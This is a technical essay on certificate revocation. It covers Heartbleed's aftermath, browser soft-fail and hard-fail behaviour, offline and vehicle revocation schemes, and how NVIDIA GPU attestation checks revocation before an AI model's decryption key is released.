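Langley was writing twelve days after the announcement of Heartbleed, a flaw in the widely used encryption library OpenSSL. TLS has a "heartbeat" feature for testing a connection, in which a client sends a short string and states its length, and the server sends the string back. Faulty versions of OpenSSL did not check the stated length, so a client could send one byte, claim to have sent 65,535, and receive tens of thousands of bytes from the server's memory. An attacker who repeated the request could obtain the server's private key. OpenSSL did not log heartbeat messages, so a site's owner could not tell whether this had happened.

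By one estimate, up to 17 percent of HTTPS web servers were vulnerable to Heartbleed. Each owner needed to repair the software, get a certificate for a new key and revoke the old certificate. In *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed*, Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues examined 628,692 valid certificates belonging to the million most popular domains. Three weeks after the announcement, over 73 percent of the vulnerable certificates had not been replaced and over 87 percent had not been revoked. In 60 percent of the cases where owners did get a new certificate, they did not revoke the old one, so a thief with its key could go on using it.

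The owners caused most of the delay. Revocations fell sharply at weekends, even just after the announcement, which suggests that people were making the requests by hand. The CAs had updated more than 95 percent of their CRLs within the previous 24 hours. Because so few certificates had been revoked, stricter browsers would also have had a limited effect. Even if every browser had checked every certificate and refused those without a status, the checks would have caught fewer than 13 percent of the vulnerable certificates three weeks after the announcement.

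Revoking certificates in bulk also generated heavy network traffic. Cloudflare, which runs servers for many websites, replaced and revoked all the certificates it managed. Netcraft (2014) counted almost 134,000 new entries in a single CRL published by the CA GlobalSign. According to Cloudflare's *The Hidden Costs of Heartbleed* (2014), that list grew from about 22 kB to 4.7 MB, and downloads of it added around 40 gigabits per second of internet traffic. That is enough for roughly 1,000 copies of the list every second.

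Cloudflare estimated that this traffic would cost $400,000 a month, assuming a price of $10 a month per megabit per second. Amazon's price calculator gave at least $952,992 before any discount. Neither figure was an actual bill, since Cloudflare carried much of the traffic itself and charged GlobalSign nothing extra. Cloudflare gave this cost as a reason it and others had been slow to revoke. Cloudflare later said that most of the clients downloading the list ran Microsoft Windows, and that the surge disrupted its own caches.

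### Gibson's objection and Langley's reply

Chrome's users got no benefit from those 134,000 revocations, according to Steve Gibson of Gibson Research Corporation. By then, Chrome had stopped making most online checks and relied on the CRLSet, its short list of selected revocations. In *An Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Chrome's CRLSets*, Gibson searched the CRLSet of 23 April 2014 for the GlobalSign key that had signed Cloudflare's certificates and did not find it, so the list could not contain any of the revocations.

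Chrome's list held 24,206 serial numbers. The security company Websense had collected records of 2.23 million revoked certificates the year before. Gibson allowed that perhaps only half of those were for websites, which meant Chrome's list covered about 2 percent of revoked website certificates.

Another of Gibson's comparisons is flawed. GRC concluded that Chrome ignored three quarters of CAs because the CRLSet covered 53 issuers, while Apple's products trusted 211 root certificates. But each of the 53 issuers was a single signing key, and one CA may have many. Liu and colleagues later made the comparison using CA keys and found CRLSet entries for only 62 of 1,584, or about 4 percent, so Gibson had overestimated the CRLSet's coverage.

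He also set up a test site, revoked.grc.com, whose certificate the CA had revoked before the site opened. Chrome displayed the site normally until its developers blocked it by hand, using a special section of the CRLSet.

Gibson mainly complained that Langley was allowing "the perfect to be the enemy of the good". Online checks can fail against a well-placed attacker, but they work in many other situations. He gave the example of a browser that stores a CRL before its user joins a hostile network, much like the later example of the laptop in the coffee shop. Gibson also recommended Firefox's optional hard-fail setting, which he had always used without a wrongful refusal.

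Langley replied on 29 April in ImperialViolet's *Revocation still doesn't work* (2014). He called the attack on the CRLSet a straw man, since he had written ten days earlier that the CRLSet was incomplete. He also denied that the stored list would usually exist, because browsers preferred OCSP and rarely downloaded a CRL. One exception was the certificate library in Windows, which fetched a CA's list once it had stored 50 OCSP responses from that CA. CAs knew this and split their lists to save bandwidth, so the part that Windows fetched would probably not include the stolen certificate. Langley wrote that if Gibson wanted browsers to store revocations in advance, he was really arguing for something like CRLSets.

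Mutton's figures mostly support Langley on this point. Just over 4 percent of valid certificates could be revoked only through a CRL, and browsers that checked CRLs might well have already had the relevant list. For most of the rest, a browser would have sent an OCSP query that the attacker could block.

Gibson was right, however, that a revocation already on the device would still work on a hostile network. Langley doubted that browsers could store them all. He had found 4.2 million revocations in a quick search of public CRLs, and these would take up 39 MB in a CRLSet. He expected about 35 million within five years, or some 300 MB. The number did not grow as he expected. Mozilla counted 8.7 million in October 2024 and fitted them into 7 MB, so storage is no longer a strong objection.

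### What browsers checked in 2015

Liu and colleagues measured how often site owners revoked certificates and whether browsers checked for revocation. They collected about 5.1 million valid website certificates from 74 scans of the whole internet made between October 2013 and March 2015. For the last six months of that period, they also downloaded 2,800 CRLs every day.

By the end, CAs had revoked more than 8 percent of unexpired certificates, mostly because of Heartbleed, up from just over 1 percent before it. But only about 0.6 percent of the certificates that servers were still using were revoked. Most owners who revoked a certificate had evidently stopped using it, and the rest had probably missed a machine or two. Someone visiting honest sites would therefore seldom come across a revoked certificate, and would have little chance to notice that the browser wasn't checking for revocation.

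To test the browsers, the team created its own root certificate and installed it on each system, so that it could issue and revoke certificates freely. Each of the 244 tests had its own web server and a new set of certificates. The tests varied the length of the certificate chain, which certificate was revoked, and whether revocation status came from a CRL or OCSP. Some used extended validation (EV) certificates, for which a CA makes extra identity checks. Others made the status unavailable in one of four ways: the status server's name did not exist, the server returned an error, it never replied, or it answered "unknown".

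The team ran the tests on 30 combinations of browser and operating system. The table shows how each browser treated a website's own certificate when the chain also contained an intermediate one:

| Browser | Checked for revocation? | If the status was unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome 44 | EV certificates only | Accepted (not tested on Linux) |
| Firefox 40 | Yes, but only through OCSP | Accepted |
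| Safari 6 to 8 | Yes | Accepted |
| Opera 31 | Yes | Accepted |
| Internet Explorer 7 to 9 | Yes | Accepted |
| Internet Explorer 10 | Yes | Asked the user |
| Internet Explorer 11 | Yes | Refused |
| Browsers on iOS, Android and Windows Phone | Never | Accepted |

Internet Explorer 11 shows that a major browser could ship with hard-fail for a site's own certificate, but it still accepted some chains when an intermediate certificate's status was missing. No browser passed every test with its default settings.

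The mobile results were the worst. The two Android browsers requested stapled responses from servers and then ignored them, opening a site even when the stapled status was "revoked". Checking takes time and uses battery power on a phone, but that doesn't explain why the browsers ignored responses they had requested.

Chrome's CRLSet did little to make up for missing revocation status. Only 41 of 392 revoked certificates belonging to the 1,000 most popular domains ever appeared in it. The Chromium Projects still say that Chrome does not generally make online revocation checks, though an administrator can turn them on.

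Liu and colleagues describe a stalemate in which site owners see no point in revoking certificates that browsers won't check, and browser makers don't think checking is worthwhile because owners rarely request revocations. They favor hard-fail, partly because it would push customers to complain to CAs with unreliable servers.

### Why nobody noticed

Hardly any customers complained, because a browser looks almost the same whether it has checked a certificate's status or failed to. For the 2011 experiment, Langley wrote a small program that returned an error to every status check. ImperialViolet reports that Internet Explorer 8 gave no sign of a problem. Firefox 3.6 removed the mark it normally showed for an EV certificate, but Langley missed this until someone pointed it out, even though he was looking for differences. Chrome 12 showed the same warning symbol it used for pages that mix encrypted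 and unencrypted content.

Three years later, Mutton found that Safari displayed the EV mark for certificates it had not checked. Chrome on Linux sometimes received the answer "revoked" and opened the site anyway, removing only the mark. Netcraft had reported this bug in August 2013, but Google rated it low severity and had not fixed it by April 2014.

Nobody else is likely to have a record of the failure. A query that an attacker blocks never reaches the CA, so the CA has nothing to log. The real website takes no part in the connection to the impostor, so it has nothing to log either. The browser could record that no answer came, but the entry would look the same as one caused by hotel Wi-Fi.

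Users assumed the checks worked. When revoked.grc.com opened normally in Chrome, people reported it to the developers as a bug. Engineers had told Gibson that there was no demand for better revocation, and GRC's *Why hasn't revocation been fixed?* replies that this was because people did not know about the problem.

As a compromise, Mutton suggested that browsers open a site even without a current status but remove the padlock. This would at least make the missing check visible, though Langley's own oversight suggests that many people would not notice.

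### When the server is slow

Soft-fail can also cause an outage, as it did on Macs in 2020. When someone opens an app, macOS may query Apple's OCSP server to check whether Apple has revoked the developer's certificate. Even Langley thought an online check was worthwhile for signed programs like these.

On 12 November 2020, the day Apple released macOS Big Sur, that server had problems for several hours. Many users clicked on an app and saw its icon bounce, but the app never opened. macOS was supposed to soft-fail. According to SentinelOne's *What Happened to My Mac?*, trustd, the part of macOS that makes the check, lets the app open if the Mac is offline or the server is unavailable. But the server was reachable and very slow, so trustd kept waiting.

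As a result, an offline Mac worked better than an online one (Daring Fireball, 2020). The developer Jeff Johnson found the cause with a tool that shows network connections. In *Apple Server Outage Makes Mac Apps Hang on Launch* (2020), a collection of users' reports, he says that denying the connection to Apple's server fixed the problem. Apple did not explain the fault that day. The Eclectic Light Company's *Will Apple honour its promises on OCSP certificate checks?* (2021) credits Johnson with revealing it the next day.

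A verifier therefore needs a time limit as well as a rule for what to do when no status arrives. With a limit of a few seconds, the same fault would have caused only a short delay each time someone opened an app. Hard-fail would have been much worse, because apps would not have opened at any point during the outage or, without stored responses, on any Mac that was offline. But Johnson's remedy of blocking the server would also have let an app with a revoked certificate open, which shows how weak soft-fail is.

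### Certificates that outlive their domain names

Even a perfect browser can enforce only the revocations that someone has requested. When a domain name lapses, the former holder still has the private key and a certificate that remains valid until it expires. If someone else registers the name, the former holder can impersonate the new owner to any visitor whose traffic they can redirect.

*Zombies in Alternate Realities* (Thottungal Valapu, Jonker and colleagues, 2026) examined 52.2 million certificates for newly registered domain names, collected between October 2025 and April 2026. About 675,000 of them remained valid after the registration of their names had ended, and CAs had revoked only 4.3 percent of these. Half of the 675,000 stayed valid for 75 days or more after the registration ended, and servers continued to present 215,000 of them for at least 60 days.

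For some 33,000 of these certificates, someone registered the domain name again while the old certificate was still valid. CAs had revoked 11.6 percent of this group, compared with 3.9 percent of the rest, so a new owner seems to make revocation more likely. But servers were still presenting 7,300 of the old certificates after the name had a new owner, typically for another 49 days. This does not prove that anyone misused them. New domain names are unusually short-lived, so the problem is probably less common on the web as a whole.

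Thottungal Valapu and colleagues conclude that revocation is not an effective defense here and recommend shorter certificate lifetimes. Their data support a narrower conclusion, that people rarely use revocation. When a CA did revoke one of these certificates, it typically cut the time the certificate would have remained valid by 82 days, or 92 percent. The study counted certificates as invalid once they were revoked and did not test whether browsers would refuse them, so the real protection may have been smaller.

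The figure is probably low because nobody involved has both the knowledge and the motive to request a revocation. The former holder loses nothing by leaving the certificate alone, the new owner may not know it exists, and no system notifies the CA that the domain name has a new owner.

Moving a website to another host can have the same result. Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025), in *Managed TLS Under Migration*, moved test domains away from four hosting platforms that had created and stored the sites' private keys. All four platforms kept presenting the old certificates until the certificates expired 11 to 18 days later, and none was revoked. Four platforms are too few to represent the industry, but the result is consistent with the larger study.

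### Which results would favor each rule

The choice between the rules depends on how often each one makes a mistake and what the mistake costs. Let *p* be the share of checks in which an honest party's status fails to arrive, and *R* the cost of refusing that party. Let *a* be the share in which a thief presents a revoked certificate and blocks its status, and *L* the cost of accepting it. Hard-fail is the better rule if

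*a × L > p × R*

Chung and colleagues found that 1.7 percent of OCSP queries failed on average in 2018. If thieves were behind one check in a million, which is purely an assumption, hard-fail would be worthwhile only if accepting a thief did more than 17,000 times as much harm as refusing an honest visitor. That might be true of a bank or a control server that opens valves, but hardly of a news site.

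If *p* were measured for a particular group of verifiers, with retries and stored responses in use, a value close to zero could favor hard-fail. Gibson's experience with Firefox suggests a low *p*, but it comes from one user. Evidence that thieves often block status checks would also favor hard-fail, but nobody has a good figure for *a* because soft-fail leaves so little trace of these attacks.

Soft-fail looks better where outages are common and refusal does serious harm, as it would have on Apple's Macs. It also looks better where thieves can rarely block the check, because it still stops most of them. A low rate of revocation also reduces *a*, since hard-fail can't stop a thief whose certificate nobody has revoked. Heartbleed and the lapsed domain names both suggest that this rate is very low on the web. Liu and colleagues would answer that owners might revoke more certificates if they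 knew that browsers would enforce revocation. Only a browser maker willing to try hard-fail could test this.

The values for a private network may be very different. The gateway's issuer can revoke a certificate as soon as an engineer reports a theft, and the plant's operator can measure *p* from its own logs. The control server can also reduce *p* by storing a revocation list, because failed downloads then matter only if they continue until the stored list is too old to use.

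## How long a disconnected device can go without news

Engineers disagree about how old a stored revocation list can be before a verifier should stop using it. Designers of offline systems have chosen limits from 30 seconds to several years, and some have set no limit.

### Why silence proves nothing

Suppose the control server holds the issuer's list number 40 and has received nothing since. The issuer may have sent nothing because it had nothing to revoke. It may have revoked the gateway's certificate in list 41, and the contractor may have blocked that list. Or the plant's connection may have failed.

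The control server has the same data in all three cases, so any rule it applies gives the same result. If it accepts the gateway when there was nothing to revoke, it also accepts the contractor's laptop when someone has withheld list 41. Stronger signatures don't help, because they only authenticate messages the server receives, and list 41 never arrived.

If an issuer publishes on a fixed schedule, even when nothing has changed, a missing message can't mean that there was no news. For this reason, the issuer in *V'CER* (Koisser, Tsudik and colleagues, 2022), a revocation system for devices with poor connections, sends out an unchanged status with a new timestamp. If the scheduled time passes without a new message, something has gone wrong, and a verifier with a trustworthy clock can stop relying on the old one.

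But an age limit has the same effect whether someone blocked the list or a cable broke, so it shuts out honest gateways along with the contractor. No cryptography can avoid this, because the verifier has the same data in both cases. Designers can choose how long a device may go without an update, add more ways for updates to arrive, or restrict what a party with an old status can do.

### Version numbers, nonces and clocks

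If each list has a higher number than the last, a verifier can store the highest number it has received and refuse anything lower. Once the control server has list 41, the contractor cannot trick it into going back to list 40. If list 41 never arrived, however, list 40 is still the highest-numbered list the server has received. A verifier that holds lists 5 and 7 can detect that it missed list 6, but not whether list 8 exists. The stored number must also survive a restart. If an engineer restores the control server from last month's backup, the stored number reverts to last month's too.

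A device can use a nonce to check that a reply is new without a clock, but the nonce has to reach the issuer and the reply has to get back to the device. The control server on the isolated network could send a nonce to the gateway, which could forward it over its mobile connection. The contractor could not get a "good" reply to a new nonce once the responder had received the revocation.

Roughtime, a protocol that began at Google, sets a device's clock using a nonce. The device sends this random number to a time server, which returns the current time with a signature that covers both, so the reply must be newer than the request. The device can ask several servers in turn and derive each nonce from the previous reply. If one server then gives a badly wrong time, the replies are evidence of it. Roughtime is useful after a power cut, but the device needs a connection each time it sets its clock.

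A signed time that arrives without a nonce, such as a broadcast, shows only that the true time is at least that late. A device can safely move its clock forward to match, but should never move it back. If these signed times are its only source of time, anyone who blocks them also stops its clock, and no revocation list will expire while the clock is stopped. An isolated verifier therefore needs its own clock that keeps running.

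Battery-backed clocks are accurate enough to tell a disconnected device whether its revocation list has expired. A quartz clock with an error of 20 parts per million drifts by about 1.7 seconds a day, or ten minutes a year, which hardly matters for a list that is valid for days. A flat battery is more serious, because many clocks then restart from a fixed date in the past, which can make an expired list look current. A verifier can guard against this by storing the latest signed time it has received and not validating any certificate while its clock shows an earlier time.

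Who controls the clock also matters. The contractor has no access to the control server, so an ordinary clock there may be adequate if the server ignores unsigned time messages from the network. *Efficient and Timely Revocation of V2X Credentials* (Scopelliti, Baumann and colleagues, 2024) considers a harder case, in which the attacker owns the car that contains the clock. It treats the car's clock as untrustworthy and notes that even a processor's protected area often has no trusted source of time.

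### Carrying a list by hand

A disconnected verifier can receive status from the presenter, as with stapling or Micali's hash chains. It can also use a cache on the local network, such as the one NVIDIA offers for accelerator attestation, or a file that someone brings in. Any of these carriers can withhold a new list, and a cache that delivers a file every hour may be delivering the same old one. The verifier must therefore judge a list's age by the date the issuer signed, not by when the list arrived.

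To keep an honest system running, the maximum age must be at least

*age of the list on arrival + longest gap between deliveries*

Suppose an engineer visits the plant every seven days with the latest list on a memory stick. The list may be a day old when the engineer copies it, and another day may pass before it reaches the control server. If the engineer misses one visit, the gap between visits is 14 days, so the control server needs a maximum age of 16 days and a list that is valid for at least as long. With the gateway's other delays, the longest exposure becomes 3 + 2 + 16 + 1 = 22 days.

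The issuer's ten-day lists would limit the exposure to 16 days, but one missed visit would shut down the plant's connections. A list two days old on arrival would expire eight days later, and the control server would then refuse every gateway for the six days until the next visit. A second engineer to cover missed visits would solve this without giving a thief more time.

### Lists passed from car to car

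Cars that exchange safety messages have the same problem on a much larger scale. *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (Brecht, Therriault and colleagues, 2018) describes a system designed for up to 300 million vehicles in the United States. Each car broadcasts signed messages giving its position and speed up to ten times a second, so that nearby cars can warn their drivers of a likely collision. A receiving car has no time to query an issuer about the sender, and may not have a connection.

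Each car has at least 20 certificates for each week and switches between them to make tracking harder. Because most cars cannot connect often, they store one to three years' worth of certificates. At 20 a week, a three-year supply is 3,120 certificates. Brecht and colleagues acknowledge that frequent renewal would make revocation lists unnecessary, but they do not think it reasonable to assume that cars could connect often enough.

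Listing all 3,120 certificates separately would soon make the list enormous. Instead, two organizations each hold a secret number, called a seed, for every car. They hash each week's seed to get the next week's, and every certificate contains a value derived from both seeds. To revoke a car, the system publishes its two seeds for the current week. Other cars can then work out the values in the revoked car's later certificates but not its earlier ones, so the list does not reveal where the car has been. A list of 10,000 revoked cars is about 400 kB.

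Carmakers were expected to provide room for at least 10,000 entries. If the list grew longer, each car would keep the entries most important to it, chosen perhaps by location or by how badly the revoked car had behaved. A car that had received the latest list could then still accept a revoked sender whose entry it had not kept.

Brecht and colleagues wanted to send the revocation list to some cars through roadside units or mobile networks, then have those cars pass it to others they met. They cite a simulation in which a single roadside unit supplied the Zurich area within a few hours. *Secure Vehicular Communication Systems* (2009) describes an earlier design in which roadside units a few kilometers apart broadcast the list at a few kilobits per second, in pieces that a car can verify separately. The paper found that every car could collect a list of hundreds of kilobytes during an average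 commute. At 3 kilobits per second, 400 kB would take about 18 minutes of uninterrupted reception.

Later work was less optimistic. *Scalable & Resilient Vehicle-Centric Certificate Revocation List Distribution in Vehicular Communication Systems* (2020) puts average daily driving time at 46 minutes and notes that delivering a full list can take longer than the trip. It examines how to send each car only the entries relevant to its trip. In *Token-based Vehicular Security System (TVSS)* (2024), roadside units keep the full list and give passing cars a short local one. At extreme speeds, cars were 6.5 times as likely to complete the update as in other systems. Relays can also attract attacks, and *Efficient, Scalable, and Resilient Vehicle-Centric Certificate Revocation List Distribution in VANETs* (2018) points out that dishonest participants could clog the channel with false list data.

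An old revocation list could do only limited harm in the American design, because cars would use the messages to warn drivers, not to brake or steer. The designers concluded in their risk assessment that the main danger was drivers switching the system off after too many false warnings. That conclusion would not hold for a car that braked automatically when it received a message.

European designs rely on expiry instead of sending cars a revocation list. *The Key to Intelligent Transportation* (2016) cites European guidance that recommends loading a car with about 1,500 certificates for a year, so a compromised car might stay active for most of that time.

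### Heartbeats and stopped clocks

Another approach is to make the misbehaving car disable itself. A protected component in each car holds the signing keys and deletes or locks them when it receives a signed order naming one of its certificates. Other cars don't need a revocation list. But the order has to pass through the car's main computer, and an attacker who controls that computer can drop it.

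Some designers added regular "keep-alive" messages and had the component delete its keys if the messages stopped. Scopelliti and colleagues point out that an attacker can deliver these messages and drop only the revocation orders. *Formal Analysis of V2X Revocation Protocols* (2017) suggested putting the orders inside the regular messages, called heartbeats. It also describes an alternative, resending an order until the car confirms that it has deleted its keys, but an attacker could prevent that indefinitely.

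Scopelliti and colleagues turned heartbeats into a complete protocol that works even if the component has no clock:

1. The revocation authority broadcasts a heartbeat containing the time and a list of recently revoked certificates, all under one signature.
2. Each car's component moves its own time forward to match, and locks its keys if one of its certificates is on the list.
3. The component puts its current time in every message it signs.
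4. Other cars reject messages that are older than a fixed window, *T*, by their own time.
5. If a component receives a message dated more than *T* ahead of its own time, it locks its keys.

The time in a heartbeat is a kind of epoch marker, a signed value sent to many devices at once to mark the current period. An attacker who withholds heartbeats to avoid a revocation also stops the component's clock. The car can still sign messages, but they all carry a time no later than the revocation. Honest cars accept them until their own clocks are *T* past that time, and those clocks may be up to *T* slow. Honest cars therefore reject all the attacker's messages within 2*T* of the revocation, or 60 seconds if *T* is 30 seconds. Scopelliti and colleagues verified the design with Tamarin, a program for proving properties of security protocols.

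The heartbeat can stay small because a revoked certificate needs to be on the list only for a time *T*. After that, a component that missed the revocation order locks its keys as soon as it receives any new heartbeat.

In a two-hour simulation of 400 vehicles, 10 percent of the vehicles were malicious and only 20 percent of heartbeats arrived without delay. Attackers forwarded heartbeats until they saw one that revoked them, then dropped it. Half of the attackers were shut out within 32 seconds, and 99 percent within 40 seconds. Encrypting the heartbeats worked even better because attackers could no longer see which ones to drop. They had to guess, and often locked their own keys before anyone had revoked them.

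The 60-second limit assumes that every honest car is no more than *T* behind the authority. If a car has lost contact with the network, its clock may also have stopped, and it could keep accepting messages from a revoked car nearby. Scopelliti and colleagues exclude this case from their main proof. They also offer a version for components with trusted clocks, in which a component locks its keys after more than *T* without a heartbeat. This stops a revoked car from signing wherever it is, but it also stops an honest car that spends more than 30 seconds in a tunnel.

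Even in the version without clocks, an honest car that falls too far behind will lock its keys when it next receives a current message, and the authority must restore it. On its own, this rule would lock the keys of any car parked overnight. A 15-minute window would make lockouts less common on the road but would raise the limit on an attacker to 30 minutes.

*SALT-V* (2025) also sends the time and the revocations together. Its roadside units broadcast a signed message, typically once a second, with all revoked certificates encoded in a Bloom filter. By the paper's formula, a filter that holds 10,000 certificates and wrongly matches one good certificate in 1,000 would take up 18 kB. Sending it every second would use 144 kilobits per second, compared with at most about 12 for the heartbeats that Scopelliti and colleagues analyzed, which list only recent revocations. Because the roadside unit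 signs these messages itself, anyone who stole its key could broadcast a false time and an empty filter.

### Neighbors that repair each other's proofs

V'CER is for devices that are too small to store long revocation lists and often miss updates. The issuer hashes all the valid certificates in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one value, the root, remains. A device proves that its certificate is one of the valid ones by presenting the few hashes needed to recalculate the root. When the issuer revokes a certificate, it recalculates the root without that certificate, so the revoked device's old proof no longer leads to the current root.

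In the example used by Koisser and colleagues, certificates last a year and the issuer keeps a separate root for each of the 52 weeks in which a certificate might expire. The roots take up about 1.7 kB. A device can check any of a million certificates using the roots, its own proof and the issuer's signature, which together take up less than 3 kB.

When two devices meet, they exchange a 50-byte summary of their roots and the issuer's 64-byte signature on it. If one device has older roots, it gets the newer ones from the other, and from then on rejects any certificate the issuer had revoked by the date of those newer roots. This typically takes about 470 bytes.

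The device's own proof may also be out of date, because a change to any certificate in its group changes the root. It can often repair the proof with hashes from other devices, especially those that store part of the tree for this purpose. Koisser and colleagues simulated up to a million devices over four weeks, with the issuer revoking 0.028 percent of certificates a day. Even when half the devices missed each update, more than 93 percent of the devices that missed it repaired their proofs without contacting the issuer. They had to meet about ten up-to-date devices on average, which would take at least two hours at the simulated rate of five meetings an hour.

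Those meetings were with devices chosen at random from the whole network. A gateway at a remote pumping station meets the same few neighbors every day, and if they have all missed an update, none can supply it to the others. The 93 percent figure is therefore more convincing for moving devices than for fixed ones.

V'CER makes withholding news harder because an attacker must keep the verifier away from every up-to-date device, not just from the issuer. But if the contractor's laptop is the first device that an out-of-date control server connects with, the server has only its old root and accepts the old proof. Koisser and colleagues acknowledge that complete isolation defeats the system until the verifier's information expires. V'CER needs clocks to enforce this expiry, though it tolerates clock errors of hours.

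The team also ran V'CER on OPS-SAT, a European Space Agency satellite that could communicate with the ground fewer than six times a day, for less than ten minutes each time. While the satellite was running its other systems, checking a proof took 0.23 seconds and processing 20 updates took 4.5 seconds, which is slow but workable.

The paper's comparison with stapling is less persuasive because it counts every device's download for stapling but only one copy of the V'CER update. By the paper's calculation, 100,000 devices fetching a 4 kB OCSP response every day would transfer about 390 MB, compared with 18.4 kB for the update. If the issuer had to send the update to each device separately, the total would be 1.84 GB, nearly five times as much as stapling. V'CER saves data where one radio broadcast can reach many devices.

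### Identity documents on a phone

A phone can hold a digital identity document that the owner shows to a shop or a police officer. *Distributed Attestation Revocation in Self-Sovereign Identity* (Chotkan, Decouchant and Pouwelse, 2022) describes a way to check such documents without a central server or a live connection. The method does not rely on the owner to pass on a revocation.

In this system, issuers publish numbered sets of revocations, and phones pass these on to each other. Each phone sends a few others a list of the issuers it has sets from, with the latest set number for each. A phone that is missing a set from an issuer it trusts requests it, checks the signature and stores it. It can then check documents offline.

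Chotkan and colleagues simulated the release of 340,000 revocations, the number of identity documents lost in the Netherlands each year. The revocations took at most 160 seconds to reach 100,000 phones. The simulation assumed fast connections, with delays of no more than 20 milliseconds per link. A test with real software was slower; one device took 13 to 18 minutes to send a million revocations to three others, mainly because the network lost packets and the program resent much of the data.

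Chotkan and colleagues leave the hardest case out of their simulation by assuming that attackers cannot drop arbitrary messages. They mention eclipse attacks, in which an attacker surrounds a phone with dishonest neighbors, and suggest contacting issuers directly where possible, which an offline phone cannot do. A phone can detect gaps from the numbers on the sets, but it cannot tell whether it is missing the latest set. The protocol also sets no age at which a phone must stop relying on its copy. A verifier could add such a limit only if issuers published regularly, even when they had nothing to revoke.

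The IETF is taking a more centralized approach. *Token Status List (TSL)* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2025) defines a signed list that covers several credential formats, including the ISO format for mobile documents. Each credential contains its position in a compressed row of bits, much as in Let's Revoke. The IETF's *Token Status List* (2024) includes support for millions of credentials, caching and offline use among its design goals. The 2026 revision by Looker, Bastian and Bormann was in the RFC Editor's queue by November 2026, the last stage before publication as a standard.

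An issuer can give such a list two time limits. The first is how long verifiers should keep a copy before fetching a newer one, and the second is an expiry date after which they must not use it. With separate limits, a verifier with an unreliable connection can, for example, try to fetch a new list every 12 hours and still use the old one for a week if the attempts fail. The issuer chooses both periods, however, so the format doesn't determine how long an offline verifier should go without an update.

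A credential can also contain its own status period. In the example in IOTA's *Revocation Timeframe 2024*, the period runs from 8:00 to 8:05. An offline verifier would need only a clock to check that period, but the owner would need a newly dated credential every five minutes. That might suit someone entering an office building, but not a hiker showing a permit in a forest with no signal.

### Payments between two offline cards

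Offline digital cash is an extreme case, because both parties may be offline and a mistake costs money. *How to design a Public Key Infrastructure* describes smartcards that could pay each other directly in a currency issued by a central bank. The cards check each other's certificates, but adding a stapled revocation status would slow down every payment.

Each card would be valid for a fixed period, typically a few years, and must work throughout that period without updates to the central bank certificates stored on it. The bank therefore has to put its next root certificate on new cards a full card lifetime before using it, and each root must be valid for at least five card lifetimes, or 15 years if cards lasted three years.

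A card without a battery can't keep time between payments. The design includes a central bank service that signs the current time, and every card stores the certificate needed to check those signatures. But an offline card gets the time only from another device, and until then its clock is stopped, like that of a car that receives no heartbeats. Without a status check, a stolen card key might remain useful for years.

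Payment systems can limit the loss by capping offline spending instead. Conventional chip cards can count their offline payments and add up the amounts, then require an online check once either figure reaches a limit. This works against a thief who steals the card, but one who extracts its key can write software that ignores the counters. The receiving card must therefore apply a limit too.

Suppose every card refuses offline payments above €50, and a thief with an extracted key makes 20 payments a day to different people. The thief could take €1,000 a day, or more than €1 million over three years. If receiving cards also required a status no more than 30 days old and could reliably tell the date, the exposure window would be 3 + 2 + 30 = 35 days, ignoring clock error. The loss would be at most €35,000, but an honest customer who had been offline for more than 30 days could not pay.

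The central bank might stop the thief sooner if recipients of the payments went online. The bank can check the money against its ledger, so the first recipient to connect could expose the fraud. By then, the thief has the goods, and the bank has to decide whether a recipient who accepted payment in good faith should bear the loss.

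## How accelerator attestation checks revocation today

The owner of an AI model needs to know about any revocation before releasing the model's decryption key. A thief who gets the key can expose the whole model, and revoking a certificate afterwards won't undo that. The owner can't limit the loss in the way a bank can cap an offline payment at €50.

Suppose an AI company rents servers with NVIDIA graphics processors (GPUs) and wants to prevent the cloud provider from copying its model. Starting with the H100, NVIDIA has offered data-center GPUs with a confidential-computing mode, which protects data from whoever runs the machine. The company stores the encrypted model on the rented server and keeps the decryption key on a key server elsewhere. The key server, which is the relying party, sends the key only after a verifier confirms that the GPU is genuine, is in the right mode and runs approved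 software. Someone who stole one GPU's signing key could pass all three checks with an ordinary computer.

### From nonce to result

Much of NVIDIA's system is closed. Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, pieced together how it works from scattered documents, the open-source part of the driver and experiments on the H100. The verifier can run on the rented server, inside a virtual machine that the cloud provider can't read. It can also run at NVIDIA, whose Remote Attestation Service (NRAS) receives the evidence and returns a signed result. Their account and NVIDIA's documentation together give these steps for a verifier on the server:

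1. The verifier collects five certificates that link the GPU's signing key to NVIDIA.
2. It replaces the root certificate with its own copy, in case someone has tampered with the driver that supplied it, and checks the signatures.
3. It asks NVIDIA's OCSP service whether the certificates in the chain are still good.
4. It sends the GPU a 32-byte nonce. The GPU returns a signed report that contains the nonce and 64 measurement records, each with a hash of a component such as firmware or configuration.
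5. The verifier reads the driver and firmware versions from the report and downloads the reference measurements that NVIDIA has signed for those versions.
6. It checks the certificates behind the reference measurements, again using OCSP.
7. It compares the GPU's measurements with the reference ones. If they match, the user can switch the GPU to its ready state.

The chain has five certificates because NVIDIA divides the work of identifying a GPU among several issuers. The last column of this table is an inference from the order in which the certificates sign each other:

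| Certificate | Where the verifier gets it | GPUs affected if NVIDIA revoked it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Its own stored copy | All, but verifiers would have to replace their copies |
| Model | The driver | All GPUs under that model certificate |
| Provisioner | The driver | All GPUs that this provisioner certified |
| Device identity | The GPU | One |
| Attestation | The GPU | One, but the GPU itself issues this certificate |

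NVIDIA would presumably block a single stolen key by revoking the device identity certificate, which also breaks the chain to the attestation certificate below it. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* recommends that anyone whose GPU chain contains a revoked certificate stop using the device or software and get a replacement.

The procedure uses two kinds of nonce. The nonce in step 4 goes to the GPU and shows that the evidence is fresh. The nonces in the OCSP requests in steps 3 and 6 go to NVIDIA's responder and show that the revocation status is fresh. Someone who has stolen the GPU's key can answer the nonce sent to the GPU, but not the ones sent to the responder.

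### Revoking a chip and revoking a driver

NVIDIA launched its OCSP service in July 2023 with support for the H100 certificates that identify devices and those that sign reference measurements. According to NVIDIA's *Releases*, an August 2024 version added support for the switches that connect GPUs to each other.

Revoking a measurement certificate has a different purpose from revoking a device certificate. If NVIDIA finds a serious flaw in a driver, it can revoke the certificate behind that driver's reference measurements. Every GPU that runs the driver then fails attestation, even if the hardware is genuine and nobody has stolen a key. To fix this, the troubleshooting guide says to switch to a driver or firmware version that NVIDIA hasn't revoked.

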